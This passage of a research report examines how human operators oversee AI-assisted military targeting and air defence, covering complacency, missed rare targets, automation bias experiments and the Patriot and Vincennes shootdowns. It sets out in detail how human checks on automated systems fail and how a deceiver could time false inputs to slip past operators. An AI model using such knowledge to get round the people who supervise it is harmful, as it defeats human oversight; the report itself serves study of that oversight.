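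Experiments suggest that this decline can be abrupt. Cummings and colleagues report a simulation in which people controlled eight, 12 or 16 Tomahawk missiles in flight. They performed significantly worse and were significantly less aware of the situation with 16 missiles than with eight or 12, whether events came slowly or quickly. Air traffic studies found a similar drop beyond 16 aircraft. The researchers caution that these results are narrow, and 16 is not a safe number for every task. The missiles and aircraft needed only occasional high-level instructions, whereas a suspicious track may need someone's full attention.

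In the four-drone experiment, Mitchell and colleagues also measured how long drones waited for their operator. Most of the waiting came from operators losing track of what was happening, rather than from giving commands or working through a queue. Faster controls would do little to reduce this waiting, so the researchers expect a firm upper limit on how many vehicles one person can supervise. More help from the computer did not always improve performance. The version that predicted busy periods and suggested ways to avoid them produced the worst results. Operators used the predictions to try to perfect the whole schedule and became overwhelmed.

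Long target lists divide attention in a similar way, but over hours instead of seconds. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) describes a demonstration in which 20 American soldiers using the Maven Smart System did targeting work that had needed 2,000 people in 2003. If each team processed 1,000 targets in an eight-hour shift, the larger team would have 16 hours of staff time for each target, and the smaller team would have less than ten minutes.

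Much of the lost time may have been spent on clerical work. *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas, 2026) cites a video in which the Pentagon's chief AI officer said staff had previously moved detections by hand across eight or nine separate systems. Cutting that work need not make checking worse, but people who handle a record several times have several chances to notice something odd, and someone has to replace those chances deliberately.

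### When delay is a choice

How long an operator can wait depends on what would happen in the meantime. If the battery's operator waits, the incoming missile might hit the airfield. A planned strike on a building usually has no such deadline, and the operator may lose nothing by taking another 45 seconds, or another day, because the building would still be there.

Mobile targets fall between these cases. A missile launcher may leave its hiding place in 20 minutes, so the commander has a deadline but can still decide not to strike. A commander who waits too long loses the chance to hit the launcher, which may be serious if it fires later.

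Armed forces have been shortening the time windows they control. The American admiral Brad Cooper, quoted by Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, said AI tools can cut processes from hours or even days to seconds. The Cairo Review's *Governing AI Under Fire in Ukraine* says Delta, Ukraine's battlefield information system, helped cut some decision cycles from hours to under 30 minutes. These figures cover whole processes, including finding and sharing information. If the software saves an hour of searching, commanders could spend part of that hour checking, or strike an hour sooner.

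Critics at a September 2026 hearing of the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission in the House of Representatives warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate it, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). The article also reports that witnesses doubted whether human approval was enough to ensure control. The commission's hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, lists the erosion of meaningful human control among the risks. The critics' warning is about a trend and does not establish how much time a person needs to authenticate a target.

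The best argument for speed is that the enemy may not wait. A 2026 commentary in Small Wars Journal argues that for some missions it may suit commanders to set limits in advance rather than give approval in real time, and that restraint could leave American forces slower and more vulnerable. This argument is persuasive when a swarm is already attacking, but much weaker when the target is a fixed building, because the enemy's speed has no bearing on whether the building's database entry is out of date. Gary Corn, a former deputy legal counsel to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Lyngaas that the question was how fast commanders choose to move despite the danger, or whether they can safely hold back.

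A deceiver can also convince a commander to act immediately when there is time to wait. A false report that a launcher is about to leave could lead the commander to move a strike from tomorrow to the next five minutes. The commander might then skip the second satellite pass that would have shown an empty field.

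## Why rare false inputs go unnoticed

Extra time protects against a false input only if the operator spends some of it checking. Complacency makes checking less likely, and people who search for something rare often miss it when it appears. The evidence for both effects comes almost entirely from cases involving ordinary faults or harmless objects that experimenters placed in a picture, where nobody was trying to exploit lapses in attention.

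### Watching a system that usually works

The founding experiments used a simple flight simulator. In one, described in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), 24 adults had three tasks on one screen. They kept a moving target centred with a joystick and pumped fuel between tanks to hold the levels steady. Software did most of the third task, watching four gauges for faults. The researchers told participants to concentrate on the two manual tasks but warned them that the software was not completely reliable and that they had to catch any fault it missed.

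Each ten-minute block contained 16 faults. When the software caught one, a red light came on and the fault disappeared within four seconds. When it missed one, the green "OK" light stayed on even though the gauge's pointer had shifted, and the participant had ten seconds to press a key. A spoofed sensor may give the operator no sign as visible as a shifted pointer.

One group used software whose reliability stayed constant. It caught 14 of the 16 faults in every block for half of the group, and nine of 16 for the other half. For the second group, the software alternated between those two levels every ten minutes. Both groups had done equally well when they practised the task by hand, but the second group was soon catching more than 80% of the faults that the software missed, while the constant group's detection rate stayed low. In the last 20 minutes, the software stopped catching faults.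 The constant group then improved but never caught up with the second group.

The researchers had predicted this from the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of "premature cognitive commitment", in which a person forms a fixed view of a device early on and repetition reinforces it. Software that keeps changing gives people less chance to form one.

In the constant-reliability group, people monitored software that missed almost half the faults no better than software that missed one in eight. This does not fit the usual explanation that people stop checking because a system is nearly always right. The subgroups were small, so the experiment could have failed to detect a real difference. Both versions were also far less reliable than an armed force would want. Parasuraman and colleagues suspected that complacency would also matter at 99% reliability or higher, but they did not test this.

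Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported two experiments with 40 people in all. When people had other tasks besides watching the gauges, those whose software had constant reliability fell substantially behind the others in detecting failures after about 20 minutes. When watching the gauges was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently, whether the software's reliability was constant or not. They were clearly able to see the faults, so people missed them in the busier version because their attention was elsewhere.

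Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey built a general account of complacency on this result in a 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*. They argued that complacency arises when several tasks compete for attention and the operator gives priority to the manual ones. They found it in experts as well as novices, and concluded that simple practice does not cure it. A battery operator who is answering the radio and briefing a commander would therefore be most likely to neglect to check the labels that the software assigns, because the software appears to be handling that task.

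Looking at the output is not always enough either. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports an experiment in which 36 people completed programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes did the work correctly, sometimes failed visibly and sometimes left a silent defect. People who missed the silent defects were often highly confident. Some made only generic checks, and some saw evidence of a defect but misinterpreted it. These were ordinary coding errors, very different from a false radar track, but the result suggests that telling supervisors to check more will not help much unless they know which check would expose the error.

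### Searching for something rare

Separate research on visual search deals directly with rarity. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to find targets in displays somewhat like those that baggage screeners see. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the displays did.

The effect also appears with more realistic pictures. In Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, Wolfe describes an experiment in which volunteers looked for guns and knives in X-ray images of luggage. They missed about 20% of the weapons when half the bags contained one, and about 40% when 2% did. The volunteers were members of the public, but Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) found in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* that trained screeners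 miss rare targets too.

The decline can be much steeper for extremely rare targets. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches by players of an airport-security game. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players seemed to adjust to each item's frequency separately. If operators do the same, a crew that sees jamming every week could still miss a kind of false track it has almost never seen.

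People miss rare targets partly because they stop searching sooner. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes eye-tracking research in which searchers looked at fewer objects when targets were rare. CREST's *detecting rare targets*, a guide from a British security research centre, adds that people often look straight at a rare target without identifying it.

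In 2007, Fleck and Mitroff challenged this explanation in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*. They suspected that people did notice many rare targets but had already pressed the "nothing here" key out of habit. Twenty young adults looked for a tool, such as a hammer, among toys, clothes, birds and fruit. Half of the participants could press another key to reverse their previous answer.

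| Displays containing a tool | Tools missed, no corrections allowed | Tools missed, corrections allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

With corrections allowed, the differences between the three miss rates were no longer statistically significant. But in later experiments with realistic X-ray images of luggage, people still missed rare targets more often even when they could correct themselves. In *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search*, participants watched for two features at once and missed the rarer one more often. This is another reason to doubt that hasty key presses explain the whole effect, since haste or general boredom should have affected both features.

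Even where Fleck and Mitroff are right, their finding offers little reassurance about weapons, because an operator who approves a launch and then realizes the mistake may be unable to recall the missile, whereas an analyst can withdraw a report a second after filing it.

The pace of work probably also matters. Fleck and Mitroff note that baggage screeners spend three to five seconds on a bag, whereas radiologists usually spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray and read fewer than 100 a day. They cite a large radiology study from 2003 that found no significant effect of rarity on accuracy, but a later paper, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, cites evidence that rarity can affect trained radiologists. An analyst who studies satellite images one by one may therefore be less prone to missing rare false images than a battery operator, though it is hard to say by how much. Slowing people down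 does not reliably help. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven earlier attempts to reduce the effect, in which neither forcing slower answers nor having two people search together improved the detection of rare targets.

### Sensitivity and the criterion

Signal detection theory distinguishes between how well people can tell two things apart and how much evidence they want before they speak up. Suppose each feed (one incoming image or track) arouses some degree of suspicion in the operator. False feeds arouse more suspicion on average than true ones, but the two ranges overlap. The operator questions a feed whenever suspicion passes a level called the criterion.

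Sensitivity, written *d′*, is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. If *H* is the share of false feeds that the operator doubts and *F* is the share of true feeds that the operator doubts, then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

where *z* converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. This assumes that suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width for true and false feeds. An operator who doubts both kinds equally often has a *d′* of zero and can't tell them apart. Moving the criterion leaves *d′* unchanged. A higher criterion means fewer mistaken doubts and more missed falsehoods.

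Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, found that when targets were rare, people could distinguish them as well as when they were common, but wanted more evidence before reporting one. People also answered "absent" sooner, which Wolfe and Van Wert attribute to a second threshold for when to stop searching.

Wanting more evidence for a rare event is reasonable. If *p* is the share of feeds that are false, an operator who wants to do the least expected harm should raise a doubt only when

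$$\frac{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{false feed})}{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{true feed})} > \frac{1-p}{p} \times \frac{C_{\text{mistaken doubt}}}{C_{\text{missed falsehood}}}$$

where *C* is the harm from each mistake. If half of all feeds are false and both mistakes are equally bad, the evidence only has to favour "false" slightly. If one feed in 1,000 is false, the evidence has to be more than 999 times as likely to come from a false feed as from a true one.

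### The price of doubting

The following numbers are illustrative and do not come from an experiment. One feed in 1,000 is false, and an operator doubts 60% of false feeds and 5% of true ones. Out of 100,000 feeds, 100 are false and the operator doubts 60 of them. The other 99,900 are true and the operator doubts 4,995 of those:

$$\frac{0.05 \times 99{,}900}{0.60 \times 100} = \frac{4{,}995}{60} \approx 83$$

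The operator mistakenly doubts about 83 genuine feeds for each false one correctly doubted. The operator is fairly good at the task, with a *d′* of about 1.9, but the ratio is poor because false feeds are rare. If each doubt leads to a 45-second call to a neighbouring unit, the crew will spend about 63 hours on calls to find 60 false feeds.

An operator in this position will probably start dismissing weaker suspicions. The table shows the effect of raising the criterion while sensitivity stays the same.

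| Share of true feeds doubted | Mistaken doubts | False feeds caught, out of 100 | Mistaken doubts per correct one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4,995 | 60 | 83 |
| 1% | 999 | 33 | 30 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 12 | 9 |

With each step down the table, the operator looks more competent, because they raise fewer mistaken doubts and a larger share of their doubts are right. But the number of false feeds they miss rises from 40 to 88. If missing a false feed were only as bad as raising a mistaken doubt, the best policy would be even stricter about when to raise a doubt, and would catch only about four in every 1,000 false feeds. The operator in the top row acts as if a miss were roughly 270 times as bad as a mistaken doubt. That may well be right when a mistaken doubt leads to one phone call and a missed false feed could bring down an airliner. During a real missile attack, a mistaken doubt could lead to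 the loss of the airfield, so the same criterion would be harder to defend.

Experiments on feedback help explain how people come to suppress their doubts. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) showed people coloured dots ranging from blue to purple and asked whether each was blue. Partway through, the share of dots from the blue half of the range fell from 50% to 10%. When a computer told people after each answer whether they were right, they became less willing to call a dot blue, but without feedback they became more willing. Their ability to tell the colours apart stayed about the same. Lyu and colleagues suggest that feedback makes people cautious because, once targets are rare, more of the mistakes it reveals are false alarms.

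Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, found a similar pattern when people searched for a letter T among Ls. The T was present in either 80% or 20% of displays. When Ts were less common, the 106 people who received feedback missed them more often, while the 98 who received none showed no reliable rise in misses but raised more false alarms. This is a conference abstract, and 20% is not very rare, but together with Lyu and colleagues' results, it suggests that rarity does not always make people miss things.

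Weapon operators get different feedback from either group. They usually find out when they have doubted a true track, because the neighbouring unit confirms the object or a colleague complains about the delay, but they may never find out when they have accepted a false one. Both experiments gave people feedback on every answer or on none, so they did not measure the effect of one-sided feedback. It seems likely to raise the criterion for calling a track false even further, because the mistakes operators learn about are mostly true tracks they doubted. The higher criterion may also persist. When Lyu and colleagues removed feedback after a run of rare targets, people tended to keep the stricter standard they had learned.

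### An opponent who chooses the moment

The example assumed that false feeds arrive at random, as ordinary faults roughly do. Suppose instead that the operator receives 1,000 feeds a day for 100 days, and an opponent sends all 100 false ones on the last day. The rate over the 100 days is still one in 1,000, but on the last day it is one in ten. An operator who kept the original criterion would raise 60 correct doubts and 45 mistaken ones that day, so a doubt would be more likely right than wrong.

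That operator would have had to keep the criterion through 99 days that produced about 4,950 mistaken doubts and no correct ones. Someone who had drifted to the bottom row of the table would catch 12 of the 100. The peacetime rate is accurate for the quiet days but is the wrong guide for the day the opponent acts.

Operators may also be slow to revise their view once the attack begins. *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, which describes an experiment on classifying ships with automated help, suggests that busy people may stop tracking how well a system performs and rely on their earlier judgement. This is conjecture, because the experiment gave people only one task. But it fits Parasuraman and Manzey's account, and operators are likely to be busiest during an attack.

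There is very little direct evidence on how often people with AI help catch deliberately deceptive inputs. None of the experiments in this section had someone trying to fool the participants, and none used a targeting display. The tests of fake satellite images and photographs used deliberate fakes, but their participants worked without AI help.

Those tests do suggest that a 60% detection rate may be far too high for a good fake. If Pavão's participants, who were right 54% of the time, had no bias towards either answer, their *d′* was about 0.2, compared with 1.9 for the operator in the example. An operator with that lower sensitivity who doubted 5% of true feeds would doubt only about 7% of false ones. If one feed in 1,000 were false, the operator would doubt roughly 670 true feeds for every false one they doubted.

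## Experiments on following wrong advice and rejecting right advice

An operator can follow automated advice when it is wrong, which is a commission error, or reject it when it is right. Psychologists study both mistakes with similar experiments. They ask people to make a decision, offer advice that is sometimes wrong, and record who takes it. In the experiments below, the researchers planted the wrong advice but did not falsify the underlying evidence, so a careful person often had a chance of noticing the error. This resembles software misreading an accurate picture. None of the experiments tested the harder case of spoofing, in which the picture is also false.

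### Early experiments in flight simulators

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, had students fly a simple simulator while watching a set of gauges. Some also had a computer aid that announced events and recommended responses. The aid was very reliable but not perfect, while the gauges were always right. When the aid failed to announce an event, its users responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for people without an aid. When the gauges contradicted the aid's recommendation, its users followed the recommendation about 65% of the time.

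Trained pilots made similar mistakes. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes a 1992 experiment by Mosier and colleagues that simulated an engine fire. An automated checklist recommended shutting down the engine that was not on fire, and 75% of the pilots using it did so despite contrary readings in the cockpit. Only 25% of pilots with a traditional checklist made the same error.

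Mary Cummings, who also worked on the four-drone experiment, applied this work to faster decisions in *Automation bias in intelligent time critical decision support systems* (2004). She argued that once a computer has produced a solution, people tend to disregard contradictory information or not look for it, and that time pressure can make this worse. Her paper mainly reviews other people's research, much of it from aviation, and later experiments give only mixed support to her claim about time pressure.

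### Failing to check and overruling one's own check

Cummings's description covers two failures. A pilot might never look at the other engine's readings, which Jovchevski and colleagues call "weak" automation bias, or might look at them and still trust the checklist more, which they call "strong" automation bias. Telling operators to check more often can help only with the weak form.

In a 2017 experiment by Lyell and colleagues, 120 final-year medical students prescribed drugs with computer support. In simple cases, wrong advice increased commission errors by 65.8% compared with no support, partly because students looked at less of the information that could have exposed the mistake.

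Evidence for the strong kind comes from Rosbach and colleagues (2025), who asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first on their own and then after seeing an AI's estimate. In 67 of 560 AI-assisted estimates, the experts dropped their own assessment for a contradictory AI recommendation. This improved the answer 29 times and replaced a correct answer with a wrong one 38 times, or in about 7% of all assisted estimates. The difference could be due to chance, so the experiment does not show that deferring to the AI was a bad policy overall.

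Klingbeil and colleagues (2024) found a much larger effect in a trust game. Players studied a partner's past choices and judged whether that partner would cooperate. Among those who thought the partner very likely to refuse, 6% cooperated without advice, and 44% cooperated when advice labelled as coming from an AI encouraged them to. The same encouragement from a human expert had no significant effect.

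Jovchevski and colleagues argue that trust is miscalibrated whenever it exceeds what the system's abilities warrant, however unsure the person feels. They are answering the objection that people who doubt their own judgement may be right to defer to a system with a good record. They imagine a loan officer who knows that a scoring program has seen few applicants with irregular incomes but still accepts its verdict on one. Their argument is convincing when the person knows the system's weakness, as the officer does. An operator who has never learned where a classifier is weak has less reason to doubt its output, and the fault may lie with whoever withheld that information.

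Their definition of automation bias also requires contrary evidence that the person could realistically have recognized. If a spoofed track leaves no such evidence on the display, an operator who accepts it has made a mistake but has not shown automation bias, and training against the bias would not have prevented the mistake.

The best available comparison for military image analysts is with radiologists. Jovchevski and colleagues report that wrong AI recommendations made radiologists of every experience level less accurate at reading mammograms, and that the least experienced were the most likely to follow them. But a 1998 study of pilots found that experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors, so experience does not reliably protect people.

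### An experiment in nine countries

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied the same question with a military task and a much larger sample. They recruited 9,000 adults, about 1,000 each in Australia, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants had to use the taper of an aircraft's wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail to decide whether it was friendly or hostile.

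Each participant began with five untimed practice rounds and learned after each one whether their answer was right. Ten timed rounds followed, five easier and then five harder. Participants had 10 or 7 seconds to identify an aircraft whose features were partly or completely hidden. In most rounds, a "team member", either an AI or a human analyst, then offered an identification, and participants could keep or change their first answer. The team member had either "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still going through it. The advice was randomly right or wrong. In the remaining rounds, participants received no advice and could not change their answer.

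People changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. Horowitz and Kahn studied how this depended on a person's background in AI, which they scored from quiz questions, exposure to the subject, and experience with programming and AI products. They predicted a nonlinear relationship: people who know nothing about AI would distrust it, people who know a little would overestimate how well they understand it, and people who know a lot would be more discerning. The table gives their statistical model's estimates of the chance of switching after AI advice.

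| Measure | At the lowest score | At the peak | At the highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI background overall | 20% | 25% | 16% |
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |

The effect is modest, and its upper end is shakier than the table suggests. If *x* is the overall background score and *p* the chance of switching, the model has the form

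$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = a + 1.289x - 1.547x^2$$

where *a* stands for everything else in the model. Setting *a* so that *p* is 20% when *x* is zero gives a peak of 25% at a score of about 0.42, and 16% at a score of 1. But nobody scored 1. At 0.86, the highest score in the paper's summary statistics, the formula gives about 19%. The model therefore supports a fall from the peak, but the figure of 16% appears to be an extrapolation beyond the people in the study.

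Switching is also an imperfect measure of automation bias, because people who switch to a right answer have used the advice well. A more direct measure counts only the switches that corrected a mistake or replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Among people who had done badly in practice, the share that corrected a mistake rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as AI background increased. This is better evidence that knowledge improves judgement, though it compares different people and doesn't test the effect of teaching them about AI.

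Other influences were similar in size. Describing the AI as well tested raised switching by 1.7 percentage points. People who trusted AI more than average responded strongly to that description, while those who trusted it less paid it little attention. Switching after AI advice rose by 3.5 points in the harder rounds, but these had more hidden features as well as tight time limits, so the rise cannot be attributed to time pressure alone.

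People who were good at the task were harder to sway. Those who got every practice round wrong switched after AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those with a perfect score. The perfect scorers also distinguished more between a well-tested AI, after whose advice they switched 20% of the time, and one still in testing (16%). The average participant got only 53% of the practice rounds right, and guessing would have scored 50%. Many had little skill of their own to rely on, so taking advice may have been quite reasonable.

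### West Point cadets

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They invited 529 cadets, and 236 completed it. For comparison, they used 702 respondents from the nine-country survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university.

Their main analysis covers the easier rounds with AI advice, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice for themselves.

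| Measure | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to wrong advice, as a share of all these rounds | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) |
| Switched to wrong advice, as a share of rounds with wrong advice | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| "Rejected" right advice, as a share of all these rounds | 44.4% (229 of 516) | 45.1% (718 of 1,592) |

The first two rows describe the same mistake with different denominators. Only about half of the rounds contained wrong advice, so leaving out the rounds with right advice roughly doubles both rates. The second row also comes from a regression that adjusts for age, sex, practice score, AI background and attitudes to AI. By those figures, cadets had about 60% lower odds of following wrong advice than civilians, although the data are compatible with odds about 20% to 80% lower.

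Even the larger percentages probably understate how often people switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one. Some participants had already made the same mistake as the AI before it advised them, so they could not switch, and the paper appears to count them as not following the advice. If first answers were as accurate as in practice (77% for cadets and 52% for civilians), cadets who started with the right answer abandoned it about 11% of the time, and civilians about 35%. This estimate is rough because practice was untimed, but it suggests the gap between the groups may be wider than the published one.

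The third row has a more serious problem. Kahn and colleagues conclude from it that both groups were more likely to discount right advice than to accept wrong advice. But if about half the rounds contained right advice, the 718 rejections by civilians and 229 by cadets would mean that each group rejected it roughly 90% of the time. The paper defines following advice as switching to it, and its supplement does not explain how the study counted people whose first answer already matched the advice. The "rejections" almost certainly include them.

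Suppose 100 cadets receive right advice and 77 have already given the right answer. If ten of the other 23 switch, this method counts 90 rejections, although only 13 cadets rejected the advice. If 100 civilians receive the same advice, 52 were already right and ten of the other 48 switch, the method again counts 90 rejections, although 38 civilians rejected the advice. The two groups could therefore differ greatly despite their nearly identical figures of 44.4% and 45.1%, which are not a usable estimate of algorithm aversion.

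Cadets switched more often when they were told the adviser was well tested (8.5%) than when they were told it was still in testing (4.6%), while civilians switched at nearly the same rate in both cases (11.7% and 11.4%). Overall switching rates are higher in the summary statistics, at 14% for cadets and 23% for civilians, so the contrast within each group is safer to rely on than the exact rates.

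Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training may explain the cadets' advantage, but they did not test this. The cadets were volunteers who received a little course credit. The civilians came from nine countries and had taken part in 2022, before ChatGPT made AI advice commonplace. AI background did not significantly predict who followed wrong advice in this comparison, which fits poorly with an explanation that depends on education about AI.

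The experiment also could not measure omission errors, because participants without advice had no chance to reconsider. No life depended on the answer, and nobody expected an enemy to tamper with the image. People in real organizations may also follow advice because it protects them from blame. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey in which Canadian judges and lawyers preferred to use risk-assessment tools because the tools reduced their own professional risk, even though many of them did not consider the tools very reliable.

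There is less evidence on serving officers. Kahn and colleagues cite Lushenko's 2025 experiment in the American military among research that found both trust in AI and conservative views about its use and oversight. These attitudes do not show how often an officer would accept a wrong target.

### Time limits

Time pressure could make people rely on a machine more, because they cannot work out the answer themselves in time, or less, because reading the advice takes time. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, cites one experiment in which time pressure increased reliance on automation and another in which it reduced reliance. In Rosbach and colleagues' experiment, time pressure did not make experts follow wrong advice more often, but their estimates lost more accuracy when they did follow it.

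Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested a time limit directly. Participants worked on reasoning puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer, and could consult an AI assistant. The researchers had secretly instructed the assistant to give the right answer on some puzzles and the tempting one on others. In the first experiment, which had no time limit, people who consulted the assistant followed right advice 92.7% of the time and wrong advice 79.8%. Access to the assistant also raised people's average confidence from 65% to 77%, although about half of its answers were wrong.

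In the second experiment, 228 people had 30 seconds for each puzzle and 257 had no time limit. Those who consulted the assistant followed its wrong advice 72.3% of the time with the limit and 74.6% without it. They followed its right advice 67.4% of the time with the limit and 80.3% without it. The limit therefore reduced their use of right advice but did not make them follow wrong advice more often. Some of the reduction may be due to people running out of time. The limit's effects on following right and wrong advice were not statistically different from each other, so there is no firm evidence that time pressure changed how well people told right advice from wrong.

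The odds of following wrong advice fell slightly under the 30-second limit, from about 2.9 to 2.6, according to the figures in the January 2026 version of Shaw and Nave's paper. These figures do not support the claim in Gupta's *There is no battlefield exception to human-centered AI* (2026) that the limit roughly tripled the odds of surrendering to a faulty AI.

The time limit still lowered accuracy. On puzzles where the assistant was wrong, regular users got 20.4% right without time pressure and 12.1% with it, while accuracy among people working alone fell from 46.9% to 32.6%. When the assistant was right, regular users under time pressure scored 71.3%, far above people working alone, which is a good reason not to take advice away from hurried operators altogether.

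### How people lose trust

Under-trust often follows a visible mistake. Jovchevski and colleagues cite 2015 research by Dietvorst and colleagues showing that people who have seen an algorithm make errors may avoid it even when it clearly outperforms human judgement. Horowitz and Kahn note that distrust grows after a failure, even if the system is normally very reliable. High expectations may make the disappointment worse. In a 2002 study by Dzindolet and colleagues, most participants predicted that an automated aid would do much better than a human one.

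False alarms can have this effect because a crew usually sees only a small part of a system's record. Suppose a crew has seen ten alarms, nine of them real, and then gets three false ones in a row. The accuracy it has observed drops from 90% to 69%. If the crew also knew that 900 of 1,000 alarms had been correct in testing, the combined figure would stay at about 90%. Without the test results, the crew would lose much more confidence than the full record justifies.

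But the crew might be right to worry. If each alarm had a 10% chance of being false, independently of the others, three in a row would all be false only one time in 1,000, so bad weather, a fault or a spoofer may have made the old record irrelevant. Distrust would then be a sensible response to new conditions rather than algorithm aversion. A spoofer could also provoke such distrust deliberately, by sending false tracks that the crew is meant to recognize.

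News of a failure elsewhere is even harder to interpret. A crew may hear that a similar battery shot down a friendly aircraft without learning how many aircraft it had identified correctly, or whether their own battery runs the same software. Research on errors that people saw for themselves suggests such a crew could overreact, although hearing about a failure may affect people less than watching one. The crew of the USS Vincennes showed in 1988 that rejecting accurate information can be as deadly as accepting false information.

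### Why reducing one error can increase the other

A general warning to trust the system less makes people less likely to follow its advice, whether the advice is right or wrong. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations and 950 are right. An operator follows 95% of the right ones and 80% of the wrong ones, so the operator rejects about 48 right recommendations and accepts 40 wrong ones. After a stern warning, the operator follows 80% of the right ones and 50% of the wrong ones. The number of wrong recommendations accepted falls to 25, but the number of right ones rejected rises to 190. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

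In signal detection terms, the warning moved the operator's criterion but left sensitivity almost unchanged, with a *d′* between right and wrong advice of about 0.8 both before and after. To reduce both errors together, people have to get better at telling good advice from bad.

In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, one group received a small bonus for each right answer and learned immediately whether each answer was correct. Compared with a group that got neither, this group followed right advice more often (92.2% against 87.6%) and wrong advice less often (57.7% against 80.0%). Their *d′*, a measure of how well they told right advice from wrong, was about 1.2, against 0.3 for the other group. The experiment did not test the bonus and the feedback separately, and weapon operators seldom get feedback that is so quick or complete. Even with both, people who consulted the assistant when it was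 wrong followed it more often than not.

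## Air-defence shootdowns: Patriot in 2003 and USS Vincennes in 1988

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. In 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Official investigations of both cases produced an unusually detailed public record of what the crews saw, believed and could still have done.

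The immediate causes in these cases were a faulty transponder, radar interference and a crew that misread accurate data, not spoofed sensors. But in both Patriot cases, the display showed a missile that did not exist, which a successful spoofer could also make it show.

### The Tornado

The Tornado was the second of a pair returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March 2003. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarizes the British inquiry into its loss.

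The battery's radar detected a real object descending towards it. Patriot's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmitters. The software's criteria were very broad because they were based on the many anti-radiation missiles in use around the world, and the Tornado met them as it began its descent. The display then showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the battery.

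The crew had been watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. The system queried the track's identity but got no reply, because the Tornado's transponder had a fault. The crew concluded that a missile was attacking them, and their rules allowed them to fire at one in self-defence. They launched an interceptor, which killed the pilot and the navigator.

The crew could have prevented this just by waiting. According to the Ministry of Defence, they had about one minute to decide, and the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who studied the shootdowns for the US Army, puts the decision time at less than ten seconds in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007). He mentions the figure in passing and does not explain when the ten seconds began. The British figure has better support, since the inquiry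 had the aircraft's data recorder and witness statements from both countries, but the two figures may measure different things. The 45-second call in the earlier airfield example would have fit within a minute but not within ten seconds.

The missing reply was also weaker evidence than it seemed, because the software had already counted it as a sign of a missile. A single fault therefore affected both the symbol on the display and the check that might have led the Patriot crew to question it. The most likely fault was a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning, so the Tornado's crew would not have known to warn anyone. The inquiry found no firm evidence that the transponder had answered any query during the mission.

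The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that the coalition's encrypted identification system had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the campaign, while Patriot engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, so there were more than 4,000 friendly flights for each missile. If one in 100 of those flights failed to reply to the identification system, there would be more than 40 such failures for each missile. Patriot would then have to distinguish the missile from the aircraft almost entirely by flight path, and its criteria were too broad for that.

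### The standby order and the F/A-18

After Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders put the launchers on standby. Hawley (2017) explains in *Patriot Wars* that the system could then stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. Commanders apparently wanted a second look at each target before firing.

The second shootdown happened in early April, with this safeguard in place. Electromagnetic interference produced a false track, which the system reported as a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters, who oversaw several batteries, ordered them to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only to prepare. But the batteries were still in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. Hawley writes that the director either did not know this would happen or forgot it under pressure.

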